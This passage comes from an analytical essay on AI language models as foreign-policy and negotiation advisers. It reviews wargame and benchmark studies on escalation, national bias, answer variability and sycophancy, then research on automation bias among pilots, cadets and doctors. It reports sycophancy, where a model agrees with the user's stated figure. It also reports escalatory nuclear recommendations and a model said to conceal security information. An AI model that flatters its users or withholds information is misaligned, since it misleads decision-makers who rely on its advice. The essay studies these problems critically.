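An adviser that never recommended a concession would be useless in most negotiations. But the games had winners and losers, and some scenarios stated that a player's opportunity might not come again. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The games are good evidence of how these models play a contest for territory under nuclear threat, but much weaker evidence of how they would advise on sharing a river, where both states can gain. In the earlier benchmark, by contrast, models mostly recommended cooperation, which suggests that how the task is set up can matter as much as the model.

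Time pressure also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the effect of the scenarios' storylines.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) covers 320 simpler games between copies of four models. War broke out in 65 per cent of the basic games, in all of the games in which the models knew that play would last exactly ten periods, and in only 42.5 per cent of the games in which they could communicate. Talks often end at a deadline, so a ministry that tested its AI adviser during calm preparation might get different advice on the last night of talks. GPT-5 was the most warlike model, with war in 96.3 per cent of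 its games, but its successor GPT-5.2 was the most passive in Payne's open-ended games, so it would be unwise to call a model aggressive or passive on the basis of one experiment.

### Different names, different answers

In the 2025 benchmark's two-choice questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 and the smaller Llama model advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time. No model advised China, India or Russia to use force that often. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?*, which added the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to the comparison, reports that all the models also gave more hawkish advice to France than to Russia or China.

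Some of the difference could have come from the scenarios, since not all of them suited every country. Jensen and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the scenarios that all five main countries shared, and the results barely changed. They suspected that the training material was responsible but drew no firm conclusion. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) instead traces geopolitical bias mainly to post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's answers after it has learned from a large collection of text. One test used invented countries with Chinese-, English-, Arabic- or Slavic-sounding names. Qwen rated "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest, while the French company Mistral's model rated "Bretherland" highest. But post-training does not always favour the developer's country, since it moved one Chinese company's model against China.

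Good advice can also differ between countries. For example, a state with weak forces should use them less readily than a state with strong ones. Without a correct answer to compare against, researchers can show that the advice changes with the country's name but not whether it should. Even the direction of a bias can be uncertain. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests whether models treat two countries alike when they swap roles. For Israel and Palestine, Saudi Arabia and Yemen, and China and Taiwan, which side the models favoured depended on how researchers asked.

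The downstream negotiator would normally ask only about her own country, so she would not see the advice the same model gives the upstream state. She could check for a slant by swapping the countries' names and asking again, but she would also need to know how much the answer varies when she repeats the same question.

AI advice on foreign policy can vary a lot when the same question is asked again. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models each of 9,514 questions on nuclear policy five times. They shuffled the answer options each time and used a setting that lets chance affect the wording. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. An officer who asked only once would not have seen that asking again might produce different advice.

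In tests by Jensen and colleagues, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models recommended these options most often when advising North Korea. Three recommended them more often when the team added sentences that described the crisis as a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. The team also cites earlier work by Shrivastava and others in which rewording a crisis, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions.

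Such results go out of date quickly. Before the American and Chinese presidents met in May 2026, Jensen and Yasir Atalan, the Futures Lab's deputy director, wrote for CSIS that DeepSeek had recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time in a follow-up study. They also wrote that DeepSeek and Qwen recommended acquiring nuclear weapons significantly more often than other models. In the team's August paper, no model recommended using them more than 1.9 per cent of the time, and no two models differed significantly in how often they recommended acquiring them. The earlier comparison covered seven models and the later one eight, so the models or the method may have changed. A ministry that chose its software based on the May figures would have had reason to reconsider by August.

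### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view or wish. One likely cause is that developers train models on human preferences, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. If a negotiator writes "I think the other side will stop at 50, do you agree?", the model may agree and give three reasons, which leaves her more confident in the figure without any new information about it.

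Dmitriev's example request, to make a draft agreement better reflect Russia's position, already includes the outcome the user wants. That is fine if he wants an advocate, but it is a problem if he treats the reply as an estimate of what the other side would accept.

There is little direct evidence on sycophancy in foreign-policy advice. In the 2026 benchmark, every question on arms control and on acquiring nuclear weapons included the opinion of a local official. Jensen and colleagues had no version without the opinion, so they could not measure its effect. A ministry could easily do so by asking for the upstream state's limit three times, with the officer's own guess given as 45, 50 and 60, and checking whether the estimate follows the guess.

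### Language, culture and lost subtext

The 2025 benchmark tested models only in English, although many negotiators work in other languages. Jensen and colleagues report a finding by Touchent that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. The cause could be cultural differences in the training text. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes it as plausible that the language of a question changes the advice, but presents its own results on this as exploratory.

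More material is also available on some countries than on others. Stefan Heumann, of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, told NPR that AI would not solve the problem of gathering intelligence on closed societies such as North Korea or Russia. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, said that America's adversaries have an advantage because the United States publishes so much about itself. If an open state and a closed one used similar models in a negotiation, the closed state would learn more from its model.

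Developers may also restrict what a model discusses. According to CEPA, a think tank, Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek and reported that the model conceals key information when asked about Estonia's security. Such omissions are harder to notice than false statements because the reader has nothing to check.

Summaries can leave things out without anyone intending it. Suppose the upstream minister says, "We cannot consider more than 50 units before the new dam is full." A summary might record that the upstream state rejects more than 50 units. This is nearly accurate, but it drops the condition, which hinted that more water might be available later. An experienced diplomat who heard the minister would probably ask when the dam will be full, while a colleague who read only the summary would write down 50 as the limit. The two CSIS benchmarks offered fixed answers, so they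 cannot measure how often summaries lose such details.

### Why negotiation hides the errors

AI tools have made customer-service agents much more productive, fp21 notes. Negotiation lacks three features that make customer service well suited to these tools. Support questions usually have a right answer, developers have millions of past conversations to learn from, and customers complain quickly if their problems aren't solved.

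Foreign policy seldom has a correct answer to check the advice against. Heumann gives the example of the 1938 Munich agreement, which people saw at the time as a step away from war but which led to catastrophe. The agreement would have scored well as advice on a benchmark that rewarded de-escalation, but rewarding firmness instead would penalize the many compromises that did keep the peace.

Feedback on the advice also comes late, if at all. The river treaty lasts twenty years, and the upstream state's instructions to its delegation might stay secret for even longer. By then the negotiator has retired and the software is no longer in use.

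The other side has good reason to hide its limit, so the downstream negotiator's ministry would count her settlement at 50 as a success.

Keeping a record of the adviser's performance could make things worse. Suppose the ministry uses it in many similar talks where the other side's true limit is always 60 units a year. Its estimates are 55 half the time and 65 the other half, so they are right on average. The other side refuses demands of 65, which the ministry records as errors, and accepts demands of 55, which it records as successes. The ministry concludes that the estimates are too high and lowers each one by 5. The other side accepts the new estimates of 50 and 60, so the ministry now records only successes. If its negotiators settle at the estimate, the ministry gives up an average of 5 units a year in each treaty.

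If an AI system underestimates how much the other side will concede, a ministry that relies on the estimate will ask for too little, and the other side's agreement will make the estimate look right. If the system overestimates, the other side's refusal can reveal the error. Larrick and Wu call this pattern asymmetric disconfirmation, though they described it in people's first guesses rather than software estimates. A ministry could detect underestimates by asking for more than the estimate in some talks, but this would sometimes cause a negotiation to fail.

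An opponent may also try to influence the adviser or find out what a delegation has asked it.

### Compared with human advisers

Defenders of AI advice can accept most of this and reply that human advisers make the same mistakes. Ambassadors become attached to the countries they serve in, intelligence reports arrive late, and junior officers tell ministers what they want to hear. Payne found that GPT-5.2 often underestimated its opponents' aggression, and he compares this to the wishful thinking of statesmen before the First World War. Because negotiating limits are secret and feedback comes late, a bad ambassador can keep a good reputation as easily as bad software can.

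The reply is fair, and the research so far only partly answers it. Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame between the United States and China with both language models and national-security experts. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Payne adds that the models failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents, which would be a serious weakness in an adviser on what a particular counterpart will accept. But the experts' choices can't be treated as the correct answers, so the experiment showed that the two groups differed, not which gave better advice.

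Human advisers also have some advantages that an error rate doesn't measure. A minister may know that the agriculture ministry always defends farmers and discount its advice. She can ask an officer where a figure came from and hold him to his answer later. Different officers tend to make different mistakes, while several delegations that use the same model may all make the same one. Defenders of AI advice could answer that a ministry can test a model on thousands of cases before using it, which it cannot do with an ambassador.

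A better comparison would use negotiations in which the limits are known. Researchers could give desk officers and AI systems the same files, ask each for the other side's limit, and measure how far and in which direction they miss. The archives record Japan's real minimum at the Washington Naval Conference, for example, but the models have probably read about it. Recently opened files or staged negotiations between professionals would avoid that problem. Researchers should also ask negotiators which estimates they doubt, since advice that is wrong slightly more often may be safer if people can tell when to distrust it.

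## What automation bias is and how it is measured

The third premise of the argument is that people accept too much wrong or slanted advice, and testing it requires defining how much is too much. A negotiator who follows a wrong estimate may have relied on it more than was justified, or she may have reasonably trusted an adviser that is usually right.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compare how much a person relies on a decision aid with how reliable the aid is, so the same level of reliance can be biased with one system and sensible with a more reliable one.

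### Commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it.

Suppose the downstream negotiator's file contains an embassy cable reporting that upstream engineers plan to release 60 units. If the adviser gives a figure of 50 and she presses for 50 without opening the cable, she makes a commission error. Now suppose she asks the adviser to list the risky clauses in the final draft. It leaves out one that lets the upstream state suspend releases in a dry year, and she signs without reading that clause closely. This is an omission error, and it is harder to trace afterwards because there is no bad advice on record.

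The cable also matters to the definition, because Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, hold that an error counts as automation bias only if evidence against the advice was available to the user. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows the bias if his instruments visibly disagree, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. They also exclude errors by people whose workload was unreasonable. By this standard, the negotiator in the original river example was not biased, because she had no way to check the figure of 50.

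Horowitz and Kahn's broader definition could still apply to her. If the adviser's estimates are often off by 10 units and she treats its estimate of 50 as a fact, she relies on the adviser too much, whether or not a cable contradicts it. This definition suits negotiation better because evidence about the other side's limit is usually thin. The narrower definition is more useful in experiments, where researchers can plant contradicting evidence and see whether people looked at it.

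Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak if the user never consults the contradicting evidence, and strong if she knows about it and follows the system anyway. They regard the first as a kind of negligence and the second as excessive deference. A reminder to read the evidence might help a negotiator who had not looked at it, but it would do little for one who had read it and still followed the system.

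### Justified trust, complacency, anchoring and aversion

A person can trust a system for good reasons and still be wrong. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes appropriate reliance as relying on automation when its information is accurate and not otherwise. Nobody manages this every time, so the practical question is whether the information was worth checking.

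Suppose the adviser's estimates are badly wrong one time in 20, an afternoon in the archive would expose half of those errors, and each uncaught error means losing 100 units of water over the life of the treaty. Checking then saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 100, or 2.5 units on average, so a negotiator should probably do it. The same odds of a mistake in the text of a toast would hardly justify five minutes of checking.

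Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it has worked well so far. Researchers disagree about whether it is separate from automation bias, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. One useful distinction is that a complacent delegate makes no error if the system never fails while she is not looking.

Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate or offer towards a number one has already seen, whoever supplied it. A buyer who hears an opening price of 35 dollars for a watch may offer more than he had planned, even if he knows the seller is bluffing. If a negotiator's estimate moved as far towards a figure from a source she knew to be worthless as towards the same figure from software, the cause would be anchoring, regardless of the software's involvement.

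Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake to automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. They point out that people who don't over-rely on automation aren't necessarily averse to it.

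### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others, in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automatic checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75 per cent did so, compared with 25 per cent of pilots using a traditional checklist. In 1996 Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for careful information seeking, a phrase that later papers repeat. It means that people use the cue as a short cut instead of looking for information themselves.

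Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes another simulation, in which pilots flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false engine-fire message. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Professionals' statements about checking are therefore weak evidence of whether they check. Kirill Dmitriev may be right that users must verify AI results every time, but his statement does not show that he does so himself.

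Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared performance on a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid was not completely reliable, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

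The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on 6 others, according to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, whereas students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

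The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. In Skitka's NASA report, however, students with the aid did better on the task as a whole, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 without it. The aided students got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer right on the 12 events where it failed. Based on these averages, the overall gain would have disappeared if the aid had failed on about a fifth of events and the students had behaved the same way. They would probably have checked a worse aid more often, so the real break-even failure rate may be higher.

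The students had ten seconds to respond to each event while doing other work. Negotiators usually have hours or days, which should make checking easier. But the students could check the aid against gauges they knew to be perfect, and negotiators have no such instrument for the limit of what another government will accept.

Research on the bias later spread to medicine, where software warns doctors about diagnoses and prescriptions. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed studies from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. It observed that most studies found better overall performance with decision support but often overlooked the new errors it could introduce. According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, the review covered 74 papers and found the bias to be a "fairly robust and generic effect".

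A later experiment on prescribing found error rates close to those in Skitka's cockpit study. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 participants and found commission errors in about 52 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the type of task. Incorrect software advice also increased omission errors by a quarter to a third.

Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that few studies reported whether errors were significantly more common than in a group without the software. Without that comparison, which the 1999 experiment included, some of the errors could be ones that people would have made anyway.

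### One hundred judgements

Following advice can improve a negotiator's results while nearly eliminating the human check on that advice. Suppose a negotiator and her adviser each answer the same 100 questions about the other side, and someone later learns the right answers. Both are right on 60 questions, only the adviser on 20, only the negotiator on 10, and neither on 10. The table shows how many answers she gets right under four ways of using the advice.

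| Who is right | Cases | She decides alone | She always follows | She always picks the right answer | She follows too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the adviser | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Only the negotiator | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 77 |

In the last column, the negotiator wrongly defers in 9 of the 10 cases where only she was right, and wrongly refuses to defer in 4 of the 20 cases where only the adviser was right. Her score is 60 + 16 + 1 = 77.

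Her ministry would see a 7-point improvement and might consider the software a success. But the adviser made 10 mistakes that she could have caught, and she caught 1. She also scored 3 points lower than she would have by following the adviser every time.

Her refusals did not help either. In the 30 cases where either she or the adviser was right, but not both, she accepted 80 per cent of the good advice and 90 per cent of the bad, following the adviser 25 times in all. If she had picked those 25 cases at random, her expected total would have been about 78, so her choices of what to refuse were slightly worse than chance.

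Another negotiator could also score 77 (60 + 10 + 7) by refusing good advice in 10 of the 20 cases and accepting bad advice in 3 of the 10. She leans towards algorithm aversion, but the total score doesn't distinguish her from the first negotiator. If accepting bad advice gives away water for twenty years and refusing good advice only delays the talks, she is the better delegate.

To measure automation bias, researchers need to count separately how often people accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice. They can do this only where they know the right answers, so most of the evidence comes from experiments and very little from real negotiations.

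### How far advice moves an estimate

When the advice is a number, researchers can also measure how much it changes a person's estimate. They ask for a first estimate, show the advice and then ask for a final estimate. Kahn and colleagues used the same sequence for a task without numbers, in which people identified a target, saw the advice and could then change their identification.

The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the adviser's that the person moves:

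weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the downstream negotiator first estimates the upstream state's limit at 58 units, the adviser gives 50, and she settles on 52. Her weight of advice is (52 − 58) / (50 − 58) = −6 / −8 = 0.75, which means that she moved three quarters of the way to the adviser's figure. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean that she adopted it completely.

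The true limit in the river example is 60, so her first estimate was off by 2 and her final one is off by 8. If she now presses for 52 and gets it, she gives up as much as 6 units a year compared with pressing for 58.

This looks like a clear case of automation bias only because the example states the true limit. If the limit had been 51, the same movement would have reduced her error from 7 units to 1. The weight measures how much she used the advice, but she cannot tell from the weight whether she should have used it that much.

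The best weight on the advice depends on how accurate she and the adviser usually are. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, it is the square of her typical error divided by the sum of the squares of both typical errors. If she is typically off by 6 units and the adviser by 3, the best weight is 36 / (36 + 9), or 0.8, so she should have moved slightly further toward the advice. If both are typically off by 6, it is 0.5. If she is off by 3 and the adviser by 6, it is 0.2, and a weight of 0.75 is far too high. A delegation will rarely know either figure. If she and the adviser have read the same cables, their errors are also likely to be related, and the adviser's agreement with her is weaker evidence than it seems.

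Even a weight that is too high may have a cause other than automation bias. She may have anchored on the number 50, or the request to reconsider may have reminded her of something. She might also have moved just as far for a human colleague. Researchers can separate these explanations by having one group reconsider without advice and giving another group the same number from a human expert.

The most useful comparison is between the weight a person gives to good advice and the weight she gives to bad advice. Someone who gives both a weight of 0.75 is following the adviser without distinguishing good advice from bad. Someone who gives good advice 0.9 and bad advice 0.2 is exercising judgement, although her average weight over equal numbers of each is a moderate 0.55.

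This measurement requires the negotiator's own first estimate. If she asks the software before she has thought of a figure, there is no 58 to compare with her final one, and neither she nor her ministry can tell how far the software moved her.

### Why people follow advice too readily

One common explanation is that people avoid mental effort when they can. Accepting 50 takes a second, while reading the file may take a day. The 1999 experiment supports this only in part. The aided students checked less, but according to Skitka's report, they felt they had tried as hard as the others and found the task just as difficult, so people may stop checking without noticing. Any attention the aided students saved on the gauges also did not improve their steering.

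Time pressure and heavy workloads make people rely on automation more, according to the earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise. Lyell and Coiera found that the bias also appeared when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. The evidence on difficulty is mixed, since Lyell and colleagues found that neither complex tasks nor interruptions made any difference in their prescribing experiment. The difficulty of checking may matter more than the difficulty of the task, which would put negotiators at risk because the advice they receive is hard to check.

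Jovchevski and colleagues cite a finding by Parasuraman and Manzey that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the user's analysis. A negotiator who asks a system what she should propose would then run a greater risk than one who asks what the upstream minister has said about dams.

Automation bias may also come from deference to authority. People tend to conform to the demands of authority figures, and Skitka and colleagues suggested that they may see computers this way, according to Aviation Today. This effect seems to depend on how easily people can get other information. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in an early study by Skitka's group, where all the relevant data were easy to reach, people who believed computers were superior were much more likely to follow wrong recommendations. The link was weak in a later study,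 and Skitka's group concluded that attention and effort matter far more than belief when information is harder to obtain.

It is also unclear whether people defer more to software than to a human expert. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which participants used numeric predictions to make decisions about teachers. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert in any of the experiments, and in the third, which used civil servants, they were less likely to. Diplomats have more in common with civil servants than with students in a flight simulator. If diplomats behave the same way, the downstream negotiator would also have accepted 50 from an intelligence analyst, so automation would not be the cause of her country's loss of water.

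People also tend to work less hard when they share responsibility. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three thought of only three quarters as many uses for an object as they did alone. Users may treat software as another member of the team and leave the checking to it. In the 1999 experiment, students made more errors of both kinds if they felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. This is only a correlation among 39 people, and they may have felt that way because they had already stopped checking.

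In a follow-up experiment, 144 students worked either alone or in pairs, and the pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the students working alone. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so the pairs were an imperfect model of a delegation. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a colleague who reads the same AI briefing provides an independent check.

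Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made significantly more errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. It is partly reasonable to check less when checks rarely find anything, but a more accurate AI adviser could leave a negotiator worse at spotting the occasional wrong figure.

People can over-rely on a system even when they underestimate its accuracy. In the 1999 experiment, the aid correctly announced 94 per cent of events. The students put the figure at about 81 per cent on average, yet they still made errors by following it. Those who thought it had given more wrong instructions made fewer errors, so opinions mattered to some extent. A negotiator who says she only half trusts her AI adviser may still follow it most of the time.

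### Whether fluent text makes it worse

The cockpit aid displayed short messages, whereas a language model can give an instruction and the reasons for it in confident prose. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, it is plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, because fluent language can convey more confidence than the answer deserves. None of the studies the review identified had tested this directly.

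There are good reasons to expect such an effect. A paragraph ready to paste into a cable saves more effort than a number alone. Human advisers often hesitate when they are guessing, and an experienced minister notices, but a model's prose seldom shows when the model is guessing.

Romeo and Conti found that explanations of AI advice can make it more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. But if the adviser gives only the number "50", the negotiator has nothing to examine. If it adds that its estimate rests on the minister's remark about the new dam, she can look up the remark and find the condition attached to it.

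An experiment could give negotiators the same estimates either as bare numbers or as fluent paragraphs, make some of the estimates wrong, and compare the weight of advice between the two formats. If the prose increased the weight of wrong estimates as much as that of right ones, it would be raising negotiators' confidence without helping them tell which estimates were right.

Evidence that AI systems are persuasive would not be enough to show this, because a persuasive adviser also convinces people when it is right. In the example of the 100 judgements, an adviser persuasive enough that the negotiator always followed its advice would raise her score from 77 to 80, but she would go from catching one in ten of its mistakes to catching none.

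## Do trained professionals over-rely on AI advice?

The third premise is that people accept too much bad advice. Trained professionals do this some of the time, and in a few experiments most of the time, but they also reject a lot of correct advice. Most of the evidence comes from military cadets and doctors. An important difference from diplomacy is that the researchers who tested them knew the right answers.

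### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. They surveyed roughly 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants practised on five aircraft and learned each time whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

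After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion and the participant could change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in training. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time. With only two possible answers, that was no better than guessing, but participants could not have known this from the description.

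People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, their likelihood of changing depended on their background in AI, which was scored from quiz questions, experience of using AI and how much they had heard about it. The estimated probability of changing was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

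The experiment gives only weak support for the worry that a short course would move foreign ministry staff from the bottom of this curve to the peak. The differences are a few percentage points, and few people were at the knowledgeable end, since only 25 of 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions right. Horowitz and Kahn also didn't give anyone a course. They compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, and those who had learned a lot about it may have been more careful to begin with.

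Changing an answer can also be reasonable. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, and guessing would have got them 2.5. Someone who does little better than chance has good reason to listen to an adviser who has supposedly passed extensive tests. People who got every practice round right changed their answers on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who got none right.

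Self-confidence probably affects diplomats in the same way, so the downstream negotiator would rely more on her adviser in her first water negotiation than in her tenth. The percentages themselves are weak evidence about her, because the participants had a few seconds, two possible answers and nothing at stake.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small grade bonus. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

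The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds and the public sample in 11.6 per cent. The paper's descriptive tables give higher rates, 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but the cadets still changed less often. The cadets switched more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was still in training (4.6 per cent), whereas the public sample switched about equally often in both cases. Neither group distinguished much between the algorithm and the human analyst.

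Kahn and colleagues also looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the estimated probability of switching to its answer was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public sample, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. This difference is the main reason the researchers consider the cadets better calibrated, meaning that how much they relied on the AI more closely matched how reliable it was. Consistent with this, the cadets were both more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers, and they tended to reject the claim that AI is more accurate than people.

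The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This is doubtful, because the reported percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four in nine of those came with AI advice, there would be about 524 such rounds, and the percentages cover 516, nearly all of them. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer when the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. Since cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, this probably happened often, and the true rate of algorithm aversion could be much lower.

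The experiment cannot show that West Point's training made the cadets better calibrated. Cadets were not randomly assigned to the academy, and those who apply and get in may already be more careful. They were also much better at the task than the public sample, which got 52 per cent of practice rounds right, and were more likely to be men and to have studied science or engineering. They answered in 2025, while the public had answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT became widely known. Statistical adjustment can account for some of these differences, but not for selection or the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the effect of training. Testing the same cadets before and after their AI courses would be more informative.

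Like the cadets, diplomats are selected and trained by their employer and expect to answer for their decisions, so a ministry need not assume that its staff would follow wrong advice as often as the public does. But the cadets were about 22 years old, and their strength was noticing how well tested the adviser was. The downstream negotiator has no such information, because nobody has tested her software's estimates of other governments' limits. The experiment also measured only commission errors, not omission errors.

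### Patriot and Vincennes

Military accidents have involved both too much and too little trust in automation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units routinely defaulted to the automated settings, which made the error harder to stop.

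The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected a correct identification from the ship's system, the opposite of over-reliance.

An order to trust the machine less might have helped the Patriot crews in 2003, but it would have been useless or harmful on the Vincennes. Both crews needed a way to tell whether the system was right in the moment. Two well-known disasters cannot show whether trusting a system too much or too little is the more common mistake, and it is hard to separate bias from the other causes. Kahn and colleagues point out that if commanders set standing procedures that have staff trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders are at fault. The Patriot crews may have been doing roughly what their organisation expected.

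Diplomats seldom have to decide within minutes whether to destroy a target, so the Vincennes case is a poor guide for them, except perhaps at the end of a conference. The Patriot case is closer to their work. If a ministry's standard briefing form had a line for the AI's estimate of the other side's limit, every delegation would get an estimate, and an officer who doubted it would need a reason to remove it.

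### Doctors who received wrong advice

Doctors are in some respects a better comparison for diplomats than cadets are. Many have years of experience, they weigh incomplete evidence, and researchers have tested them with advice from language models. An older type of experiment shows how strong over-reliance can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

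Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a real AI product, and were wrong once in every three or four cases, which is probably more often than a hospital would accept. Experience gave some protection, but it might give a senior diplomat less, since negotiators get less feedback than radiologists, who can often find out whether a suspicious shadow was cancer.

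Doctors trained to evaluate AI answers critically still did worse when the advice was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included this skill. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half had access to recommendations without errors, while the other half had access to recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three cases.

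Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. That gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors did no harm in the other three, physicians lost an average of about 28 points on each case with an error. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

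The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes only two groups, both of which could consult ChatGPT. The trial therefore shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice, which a ministry needs to know when deciding whether to give its delegations an AI adviser.

Some of the harm seems avoidable. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw ratings of the recommendations' likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. Without the ratings, physicians evidently accepted some errors that they were able to catch.

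### When the advice comes with a source

A negotiator would probably trust an estimate more if it cited an embassy cable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors respond to citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer to each question with passages from guidelines or a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

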